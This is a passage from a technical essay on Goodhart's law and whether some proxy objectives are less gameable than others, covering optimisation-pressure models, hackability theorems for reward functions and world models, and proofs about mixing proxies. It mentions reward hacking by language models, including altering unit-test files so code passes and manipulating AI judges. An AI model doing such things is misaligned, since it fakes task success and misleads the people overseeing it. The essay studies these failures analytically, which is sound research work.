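# Can Some Objectives Be Less Gameable Than Others? Goodhart's Law, Proxy Objectives and the Limit of Strong Optimisation

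## Proxy objectives, optimisation pressure and what a ranking would require

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The problem arises whenever someone pursues a goal that is hard to observe by raising a number that is easy to observe. For instance, schools exist to teach, but learning can't be observed directly, so a ministry judges schools by exam results. Teachers then start drilling the questions that usually come up, and results rise. Learning may also rise for a time, because some drilling is useful, but eventually every extra hour spent on exam technique replaces an hour spent on the subject itself.

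A company that trains a language model to write software runs into the same problem. It wants working code, which takes an expert to judge, so it runs each program against unit tests (small automatic checks that a given input produces the right output) and rewards the model when the tests pass. A program can pass by doing the task correctly, but it can also pass because it contains the expected answers to those inputs, or because the model, having access to the test files, has altered them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the known forms of gaming. It traces the general problem to compression, meaning that scoring reduces many features of an output to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

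The ministry could have relied on inspections, and the company could have paid programmers to rate the code, but those measures have faults too. The question is whether some imperfect measures are safer to optimise than others, and whether they stay safer as optimisation gets stronger.

### Origins of the law

The British economist Charles Goodhart named the law, half in jest, in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and lists Goodhart's as the first to refer to the law. He has since told Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles.

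Goodhart's law grew out of central banks' efforts in the early 1970s to control inflation using a measure of the money supply as a guide. In Goodhart's own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The banks had in effect ranked the measures by track record, and that ranking failed once they used it to guide policy.

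The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law while studying the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably has precedence. The sentence most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. Her version is blunter than Goodhart's, whose phrase "tend to collapse" leaves more room for some measures to last longer than others.

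### The terms

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, expressed as a function that scores outcomes or behaviour. Usually nobody can write this function down, so the designer optimises a measurable stand-in, called the *proxy objective* or proxy. For language models, a common proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. OpenAI explains that reward models are practical because a person has to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or accurate, while a network can predict that person's judgement using few resources and as often as training requires. OpenAI adds that human preferences can also fail to capture what people care about, so even the "true" objective in an experiment may be a proxy.

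A *policy* is a rule, possibly with random choices, that determines what an agent does in each situation. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The *return* of a policy is its expected total reward. Reward can be measured by either the true objective or the proxy, so each policy has a true return and a proxy return. Optimisation starts from a *reference policy*, such as the language model before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

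The reference policy matters because most of the evidence for a proxy comes from behaviour close to that policy's. According to Wang and colleagues, high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the data behind the proxy, where it is largely a guess whether the proxy still agrees with real quality.

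### Four ways to model optimisation pressure

A theorem about hard optimisation needs a definition of "hard". The simplest definition uses *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and optimisation pressure grows with n. The method is crude but works well in practice. OpenAI found that picking the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

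In a second model, Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who permits only states of the world whose proxy score is at least a threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure. The model suits proofs because it turns the problem into finding how well the states that meet the threshold score, on average, on the true objective.

The third model limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and it measures the distance by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible output y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average those logarithms using the new probabilities:

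KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) × log[new(y) / reference(y)]

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability ½. Best-of-2 returns the bad output only when both draws are bad, so the probabilities become ¾ and ¼. The KL divergence from the original model is ¾ × log 1.5 + ¼ × log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). As n grows, the good output becomes nearly certain and the divergence approaches its upper limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the good output had started with a probability of one in a million, making it certain would have produced a divergence of log 1,000,000, about 13.8 nats. KL divergence therefore depends on how rare the new behaviour was under the original model.

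Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Researchers had long treated it as exact. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the actual divergence of the two-output model is 0.69. The formula is close when every output is very unlikely relative to the number of samples, which can be true of long texts but often isn't of short answers. An overstated divergence stretches the curve in a plot of true quality against KL divergence.

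In the KL model, the optimiser looks for the policy with the highest proxy return within a fixed KL budget. Training usually replaces the budget with a penalty, maximising the proxy return minus β times the divergence, where β is set by the designer. The exact solution multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(proxy score / β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If one output scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

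KL divergence also gives a rough common scale for the different models. Keeping only outputs that pass a test one in a thousand would pass produces a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. The scale is imperfect because two methods can change the outputs in different ways at the same KL divergence. OpenAI found best-of-n more efficient than reinforcement learning when the divergence is small.

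The last model drops the reference policy and maximises the proxy exactly, by selecting the policy with the highest proxy return among all those available. This is one version of the *strong-optimisation limit*. The others let n grow without bound, raise the threshold towards the highest attainable score, or increase the KL budget indefinitely. These limits can differ. The sampling and threshold models can only select outputs that the reference policy already produces with some probability, however small. A finite KL budget imposes the same restriction, because any policy that produces other outputs has infinite divergence from the reference policy. Exact maximisation can select a policy that behaves in ways the reference policy never does, so a guarantee proved for one model may not hold for another.

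### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation pressure makes a proxy diverge from the true objective. They build on Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each with basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Height helps in basketball, but a team that drafts by height alone will miss the best player, who is 6′3″. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the true score plus independent random error, so a very high proxy score usually reflects both quality and luck. If the true score and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread, an option that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected true score of 5. Selecting harder still improves the expected true score, but by half as much as the proxy score rises, and a proxy with less noise is better at every level of optimisation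 pressure. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid. Whether it is benign depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that errors with a sufficiently heavy tail can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant gives a geometric version in which proxy and true scores are plotted on two axes, have a correlated bell-shaped distribution, and are feasible only within a circle. The point with the highest proxy score is selected from n random draws. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 10, the selected point's true score rises with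 n to about 6, then falls because of the boundary. A point with a proxy score of 9.5 can have a true score of at most 3.1, and the point with the highest feasible proxy score, 10, has a true score of zero, no better than an average draw. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider this mechanism harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

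*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Under Garrabrant's stricter definition, the effect disappears when one only selects among naturally occurring cases. The longest of a model's ordinary answers may well be an informative one, whereas training the model to write at length can make its answers longer without making them more informative. On that definition, the damage depends on the method of optimisation as well as on the proxy.

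*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with aims of its own, such as the aspiring player who lies about his height. Goodhart himself has since modelled a case with Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), in which people can, at some cost, inflate the features used in a published scoring formula, such as a lender's. If inflating a feature by an amount a costs ca²/2, a person will inflate a feature with weight b by b/c, which adds b²/c to the predicted score. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the distortion. If features are equally costly to fake, putting weight 2 on one feature produces twice as much distortion as putting weight 1 on each of two. This ranks the two proxies by gameability, but the ranking holds only while the cost of manipulation doesn't change.

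Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their results to cover the adversarial case, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the patterns they had found might break down once models could do this. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating AI judges and altering tests as established categories of reward hacking.

### What "less gameable" has to hold fixed

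Calling proxy A less gameable than proxy B means that the true objective fares better when someone optimises A than when someone optimises B. This comparison has no definite answer until the true objective is settled. Unit tests may serve the software company better than programmers' ratings if it wants programs that return correct results, but they do not measure whether other people can maintain the code.

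The available options must also match. A model that can edit the test files can reach a perfect score in a way that a model without that access can't, so the same tests can be a good proxy in one setting and useless in another. Adding an option can never lower the highest attainable proxy score, but it can lower the true score of the option that attains it.

Objectives also have to be compared at the same optimisation pressure, because which one is better can depend on the pressure. Suppose A is a noisy rating, and selecting on it brings modest but real gains. B agrees with the true objective perfectly, except that each draw from the reference policy has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a broken program to which B gives the top score. With the best of 10 samples, a broken program turns up about once in a thousand attempts, and B is clearly the better choice. With the best of 100,000, a broken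 program is among the samples more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and B selects it whenever it appears.

Even with all this fixed, some pairs of proxies may have no order. A *complete ranking* compares every pair, allowing ties, while a *partial order* compares some pairs and not others. Suppose a ministry judges exams only by their loopholes. If a second exam has every loophole in the first and some others, the first ranks higher. If each has a loophole that the other lacks, the criterion doesn't rank them. A partial order can still be useful, since a designer choosing between two candidates only needs those two to be ranked. A yes-or-no test gives less information. For example, testing whether a proxy and the true objective form a *hackable pair*, meaning that they rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders, divides proxies into two groups but doesn't rank the proxies within either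 group.

A ranking of proxies can therefore fail in three ways. Two proxies may not be comparable, like the two exams with different loopholes. Their order may change as pressure grows, as it does for the noisy rating and the precise proxy with a rare flaw. Or all the proxies may end equally bad, as in Garrabrant's circle. There, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 does better than one with a correlation of 0.8 at every moderate level of pressure, and the true score peaks at about 7 instead of 6. With enough samples, though, the true score ends at zero under both.

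LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a discussion site much concerned with AI, points out that a proxy describes the goal only in part, while an optimiser maximises the whole proxy. Pessimists conclude from this that under enough pressure every proxy fails and any ranking of them becomes worthless. Others argue that proxies fail for particular reasons, such as the shape of their errors or the options left open to the optimiser, and that a designer who understands those reasons can choose a proxy that stays safer however hard the optimiser searches.

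## Proofs that almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an increase in the proxy return can never reduce the true return. They proved that, if policies can involve chance, this essentially requires a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. They assumed nothing about how the optimiser searches. They wanted a guarantee covering every pair of policies it might move between, because reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that isn't the best available, and better training can then suddenly produce new behaviour.

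Write J₁(π) for the return of policy π under a reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. The two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that they rank in strictly opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. Ties don't make a pair hackable, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies with different true returns.

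Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. *Equivalent* reward functions rank all policies the same way, and a *trivial* reward function gives every policy the same return, which leaves nothing to optimise. The interesting case would be a proxy that omits part of what the designer wants but is still safe to optimise.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A reward function assigns points to each room, and the return is the total for the rooms cleaned. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1].

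The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores the kitchen but is safe. To raise its score, the robot has to clean at least one more of the other two rooms. At worst, it stops cleaning the kitchen in exchange, which is worth the same as one room, so the true return cannot fall. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is not safe, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true returns are 1 and 2.

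A proxy can also treat rooms of different value as equal. The proxy [1, 1, 1] counts rooms. Counting is safe if the true rewards are [1, 1.5, 2], because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. It fails if they are [1, 1.5, 3], because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone but are worth 2.5, while the kitchen is worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that omissions are fine if everything left out matters less, in total, than any single thing left in. This isn't reliable even in the three-room example. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The attic is worth less than either other room, so by this intuition it can be left out. But the resulting proxy, [0, 1.5, 2], ranks the kitchen alone above the attic and bedroom together, even though their true reward is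 higher (2.5 against 2). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they found no simple rule for safe omissions.

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, [1, 1, 0] fails too. Cleaning only the bedroom, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Counting rooms also fails when the true rewards are [1, 1.5, 2]. Always cleaning the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the kitchen nine days in ten has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8. The proxies were safe only because the robot had to trade whole rooms. Choosing at random lets it trade even a small chance of cleaning one room for the certainty of cleaning another.

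### Why random policies break almost every proxy

The general result, Theorem 1, applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the reward depends only on the current step. It requires a policy set that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. On such a set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The set of all policies qualifies. (The paper's abstract states that one of the two rewards must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent case.)

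A short proof covers agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick with it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every return in between. For any other policy, one mixture therefore matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other.

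For example, suppose the true rewards are [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], where the last entry is for cleaning the kitchen. The best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1, the same as cleaning the whole house one day in three, and a proxy return of 0, the same as never cleaning. An equal mixture of never cleaning and cleaning the whole house one day in three amounts to cleaning the whole house one day in six. This mixture has a proxy return of 1/3 and a true return of 1/2, so switching to it from the kitchen policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

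Theorem 1 concerns *stationary* policies, which choose their action probabilities from the current state alone. Such a policy can't toss one coin and remember it. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction and keeping to it, while mixing the action probabilities means choosing afresh at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore work with *visit counts*. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the return is

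J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Return is thus linear in the visit counts, even where it is a complicated function of the action probabilities.

For the robot, the visit counts reduce to the probabilities of cleaning each room, which form a cube. Raising the bedroom's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy return of [1, 1, 0] by 0.1 and reduces the true return by 0.1. Because both returns are linear, this change has the same effect from any starting point that allows it. The deterministic policies are the cube's eight corners, so no such small step leads from one to another.

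In a larger environment, the visit counts that give the same true return form a flat surface, and so do those that give the same proxy return. If the two surfaces cross, a wedge between them contains visit counts with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Any open set of policies includes some with visit counts in that wedge, because small changes in action probabilities can move the visit counts in every feasible direction. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide, in which case the two rewards give either the same ranking of policies or the reverse ranking.

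Two reward functions can look quite different and still rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which changes preserve this order. A designer can multiply the reward by a positive constant, shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, or use *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the policy can't affect. For example, a designer can give an agent in a maze points for approaching the exit, as long as it loses them, suitably discounted, when it turns back. The changed reward still contains the whole true objective, so these changes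 don't help a designer who can't specify that objective.

The theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies, which a competent optimiser won't end up with. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any ε > 0, the policies within ε of the highest proxy return still contain an open set. Take the proxy [1, 1, 0] again, whose highest possible score is 2, and keep only policies that score at least 1.9. This doesn't restrict how often the kitchen is cleaned. Always cleaning the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 and has a true return of 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 95 per cent of the time and the kitchen always scores 1.9 and has a true return of 2.9.

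The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies. Skalse points out that it covers policies close to a given base policy too, in a later post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. A KL budget therefore doesn't make a proxy unhackable, but it does limit the damage in these finite environments, because policies that behave almost identically have similar true returns.

### Finite policy sets and simplification

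Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for these sets, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Each strict ranking of two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but reverses no rankings. The path must avoid trivial reward functions, which tie all policies.

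Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. The simplest case where the theorem fails is a set of two policies. A second reward function can only rank them the same way, reverse their order or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the correction minor because the condition is easy to meet.

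A useful guarantee is still possible when the policy set is small enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The optimal policy therefore can't beat the reference policy on the learned reward while doing worse on the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

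Skalse and colleagues also define a narrower relation that comes closer to a ranking of proxies. A *simplification* of a reward function turns some strict rankings into ties, keeps all existing ties and reverses nothing. If the robot is again deterministic and the true rewards are [4, 2, 1], then [4, 2, 0] is a simplification, and [4, 0, 0] is a simplification of [4, 2, 0]. Each discards distinctions without introducing errors, so a designer could rank proxies by how much they retain. The ranking would be a partial order, because many proxies are not simplifications of one another. For instance, [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] but doesn't simplify it, because it gives different rewards for the attic and the kitchen, which the owner values equally.

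Even when the set of policies is finite, a designer can't always give equal reward to policies that seem interchangeable. If cleaning all three rooms earns the same as cleaning all but the attic, the attic must be worth zero in every other combination too. Skalse and colleagues also study a world with two states, where the agent chooses its next state at each step. It has four deterministic policies: always go to the first state, stay put, always go to the second, and alternate. Suppose that is their order from worst to best. Some reward function ties the two worst and keeps the rest of the order, but any that ties the middle two without reversing any of the order must tie all four.

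On any policy set that contains an open set, Theorem 1 rules out every simplification except the trivial reward, so this partial order is otherwise empty. Suppose policies can be random and the true rewards are [4, 2, 1], with 2 for cleaning the bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen. The proxy [4, 2, 0], which changes only the kitchen's reward, ranks cleaning the bedroom one day in ten above always cleaning the kitchen, although the true returns are 0.2 and 1. A pass mark also fails as a simplification of a quality score. If programs of quality 5 or more pass, a policy that always writes programs of quality 5 always passes, while one that writes programs of quality 10 or 4 with equal probability passes only half the time, despite its higher average quality of 7. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy. They hoped that simplification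 might work similarly to quantilizers, which they describe as choosing at random among the best policies, but no non-trivial simplification is available on such a rich policy set.

Skalse later judged that the result on finite sets is unlikely to help much in practice. The result works by perturbing the true reward slightly, and a designer who could do that would already have the true reward.

### Errors in a learned world model

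An agent with exactly the right reward may still optimise the wrong thing if it trains inside a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts which state will follow each action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two such models *exploitable* if, under the same reward, some policy does strictly better than another in one model and strictly worse in the other. In the case that matters, one model is the simulator and the other is the real environment.

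The proof for rewards doesn't carry over to world models, because the same policy has different visit counts in different worlds, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare gradients instead. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its return fastest. If the gradients in the simulator and the real environment point in different directions at some policy, some small change improves the return in one and reduces it in the other. If they point the same way everywhere, the two worlds rank all policies identically. So on any policy set containing an open set, two world models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The argument also works for two reward functions, so Theorem 1 follows as a special case.

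A neural network often has far fewer weights than there are situations to respond to, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set, in which case Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply. Even then, if the gradients of the true and proxy returns with respect to the weights are not parallel at some setting, a small change to the weights raises one return and lowers the other.

A finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect world model exists. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with two states and three policies. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both states, the second in one state and the third in neither. Every world model ranks them in that order, so no model of that world can be unexploitable without being equivalent to it.

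They therefore relax the definition. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if one policy is better by more than ε in the first world and the other is better by more than ε in the second. Whether this can happen depends on the model's error and on how far ahead the agent plans. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model assigns to any set of next states, over all states and actions. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count. The models cannot be ε-exploitable on any policy set if this horizon is no longer than

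H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With an error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Doubling it to 22 would require reducing the error to about 0.0023, less than a quarter as large. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps here.

This lets a designer rank world models by their guarantees, but a pair with a better guarantee can disagree more in practice. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest actual disagreement for several pairs of models with a horizon of 10 steps, where the highest possible return is 10. A pair with an error of δ = 0.81 disagreed by at most 0.66, while a pair with δ = 0.64 disagreed by as much as 4.35. The guarantees also become worthless over long horizons. For any error above zero, the worst disagreement that the bound allows approaches the entire return at stake as the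 horizon grows, though better models keep a useful guarantee for longer.

### Hackable proxies that do no harm

Hackability is a poor tool for choosing between proxies, because it is a yes-or-no test that nearly all proxies fail on rich policy sets. If the owner values the three rooms equally, the proxy [1, 1, 0.999] is hackable, because cleaning the bedroom 99.95 per cent of the time scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen but is worth 0.0005 less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the robot for leaving all three rooms dirty is also hackable, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

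A designer also can't rank proxies by comparing only neighbouring ones, because unhackability isn't *transitive*. A and C can be hackable even if A and B are unhackable and so are B and C. In the deterministic robot example, [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] are unhackable, as are [1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0], but [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] are hackable. A designer who removed one room at a time and checked each proxy only against the previous one would approve [1, 0, 0], even though it is hackable relative to the original.

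More importantly, the existence of a badly ranked pair doesn't determine what strong optimisation will produce. The proxies [1, 1, 0.999] and [1, 1, −0.001] are both hackable. The robot maximises the first by cleaning the whole house, which is exactly what the owner wants, but it maximises the second by skipping the kitchen, for a true return of 2 instead of 3.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that separates these cases. It studies language models trained on several rewards at once, and counts a combined reward as hacked only if every policy that maximises it has a lower true return than some policy with a lower combined score. In the paper's simplified model, a language model can aim for a short answer or a correct one. Suppose aiming for brevity always produces a short answer, which is correct 10 per cent of the time, while aiming for correctness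 produces a correct answer 91 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent of the time. If each property earns one point, aiming for brevity scores 1.1 on average and aiming for correctness scores 1.01. Maximising the sum therefore gives 10 per cent accuracy instead of 91, even though both rewards measure something the designer wants.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommended using them only to train policies in a controlled setting and checking the results before deployment. The checking is sensible, but the theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, as [1, 1, 0.999] shows. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and stressing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

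Their main objection to their own definition is that it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return may be so complex that no optimiser would find it. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does little harm if the proxy gives no credit for that. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because an optimiser might find one early in training, which would make the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon it for a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

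They propose two ways to weaken the definition. An approximate version would ignore a misranked pair of policies unless their true returns differ by more than some tolerance. For the robot with random choices and equally valuable rooms, the required tolerance is 0.001 for [1, 1, 0.999], 1 for [1, 1, 0] and 2 for [1, 0, 0], so proxies that all failed the original test can now be ranked. The ranking still reflects worst cases, though. The proxy [1, 1, 0.01] needs a tolerance of 0.99, even though maximising it gets the whole house cleaned. A probabilistic version would measure how many policies the proxy misranks, weighted by how likely the optimiser is to encounter them. This is closer to what a designer needs to compare two proxies by degree, but it requires assumptions about the optimiser's search, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

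## Proofs about when one proxy is safer than another

To choose between two flawed proxies, even if both are hackable, it is enough to know that optimising one will never leave the true return lower than optimising the other. For some pairs, a few lines of algebra prove this for every environment and every level of optimisation pressure. Most pairs have no such guarantee, and economists and machine-learning researchers have instead ranked proxies by a single number, such as an angle or a distance.

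### Mixing in the true reward

Let R be the true reward, B any proxy, and A a second proxy that mixes the two:

A = aR + bB, with a > 0 and b ≥ 0.

In any set of options, the one with the highest A score has a true score at least as high as that of the one with the highest B score. The options can be outputs, outcomes or whole policies scored by their returns.

The proof adds two inequalities. Since x is the best option for A,

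aR(x) + bB(x) ≥ aR(y) + bB(y).

Since y is the best option for B, and b isn't negative,

bB(y) ≥ bB(x).

Adding these cancels the B terms and leaves aR(x) ≥ aR(y), so R(x) ≥ R(y). Moving from y to x can't raise the B score, because y already has the highest one available, so any gain in the A score must come from the true reward in the mixture.

The argument assumes only that both optimisers choose from the same options. These can be all policies or just those within a KL budget, such as 5 nats, so the ordering of A and B holds under exact maximisation and at every shared budget. In best-of-n sampling, A's pick from any batch of n outputs is at least as good as B's pick from the same batch. The result also covers selection by threshold if both proxies keep the same share of outputs, such as the top 1 per cent, and don't just use the same cut-off score.

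Under a fixed KL penalty, the scale of the reward affects which proxy does better. Suppose B = 10R and A is the average of R and B, or 5.5R. Both rank everything correctly, but with the same penalty, B's larger values push the policy further from the reference policy, so B produces the higher true return. With the same KL budget, the two proxies produce the same true return.

Real optimisers also stop short of the best score. If each one gets within ε of the maximum for its own proxy, the same algebra shows that A's true score can fall below B's by at most (1 + b)ε/a. When b = 1 and a = 0.01, that limit is 200ε, so a small amount of the true reward gives little protection when the optimiser is imprecise.

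When proxies mix R and B in different proportions, one with a larger share of R is never worse than one with a smaller share. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) built its test proxies this way, moving in steps from the true reward towards a randomly chosen one in small simulated environments. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose with optimisation pressure and then fell. Such falls are consistent with the mixing result, which implies that when an optimiser maximises each proxy in a sequence exactly, those closer to the true reward finish with at least as high a true return as those further away.

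### Repairing every error or only one

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values the three rooms equally, so R = [1, 1, 1], but the current proxy, B = [1, 0, 0], rewards only the attic. One way to improve it is to correct both errors halfway, which gives [1, ½, ½]. Doubling every entry doesn't affect the robot's choices, so call this proxy A = [2, 1, 1], which is a mixture because it equals R + B. Another is to correct the bedroom's reward completely and leave the kitchen's unchanged, which gives C = [1, 1, 0].

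Now the robot can choose between two weekly plans. In the first, it cleans the bedroom once. In the second, it cleans the kitchen twice, and also cleans the attic one week in ten.

| Reward | First plan (0, 1, 0) | Second plan (0.1, 0, 2) | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = [1, 1, 1] | 1 | 2.1 | second |
| A = [2, 1, 1] | 1 | 2.2 | second |
| B = [1, 0, 0] | 0 | 0.1 | second |
| C = [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 0.1 | first |

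C rewards two of the rooms the owner cares about and B rewards only one, yet C selects the worse plan. B selects the better plan only because that plan happens to include a little attic cleaning. C does better with other plans. For example, if the robot can clean either the attic once or the bedroom twice, B selects the attic, for a true score of 1, and C selects the bedroom, for a true score of 2.

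A can never do worse than B, but it can do worse than C. Suppose the choice is between one attic cleaning and a plan of (0, 1.5, 0.4). A scores the attic cleaning at 2 and the other plan at 1.9, so it selects the attic cleaning, which the owner values at 1. C selects the other plan, which the owner values at 1.9.

Shrinking all of a proxy's errors by the same proportion is therefore safe in every environment, but removing one error entirely can make things worse. This matters for methods that patch a proxy where it fails. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* treats the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction, and trains a neural network to estimate it from human preferences. The training favours lowering rewards that were too high and leaving the rest alone. In experiments with simulated preferences, the method beat its competitors on reward-hacking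 benchmarks, often with far fewer comparisons. But a correction confined to a few transitions isn't generally a mixture, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that each round of repair helps.

### Why most pairs have no order

The mixing result has a converse. If A is not a mixture of R and B with non-negative weights, some environment makes B the better choice. (This assumes that no reward is zero everywhere and that B isn't the exact opposite of R, since a proxy that selects the worst available option can't beat anything.)

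We can see why by picturing the rewards as arrows from a common point. The mixtures of R and B fill the wedge between those two arrows, and A lies outside it. By Farkas's lemma, a plane through the common point can then separate A from the wedge. An arrow d perpendicular to a suitable plane, pointing to A's side, describes a change in outcomes that raises the A score and lowers both the B score and the true score. We can then construct an environment with two options that differ by d. Maximising A selects the option with the change, while maximising B selects the one without it, which has the higher true score.

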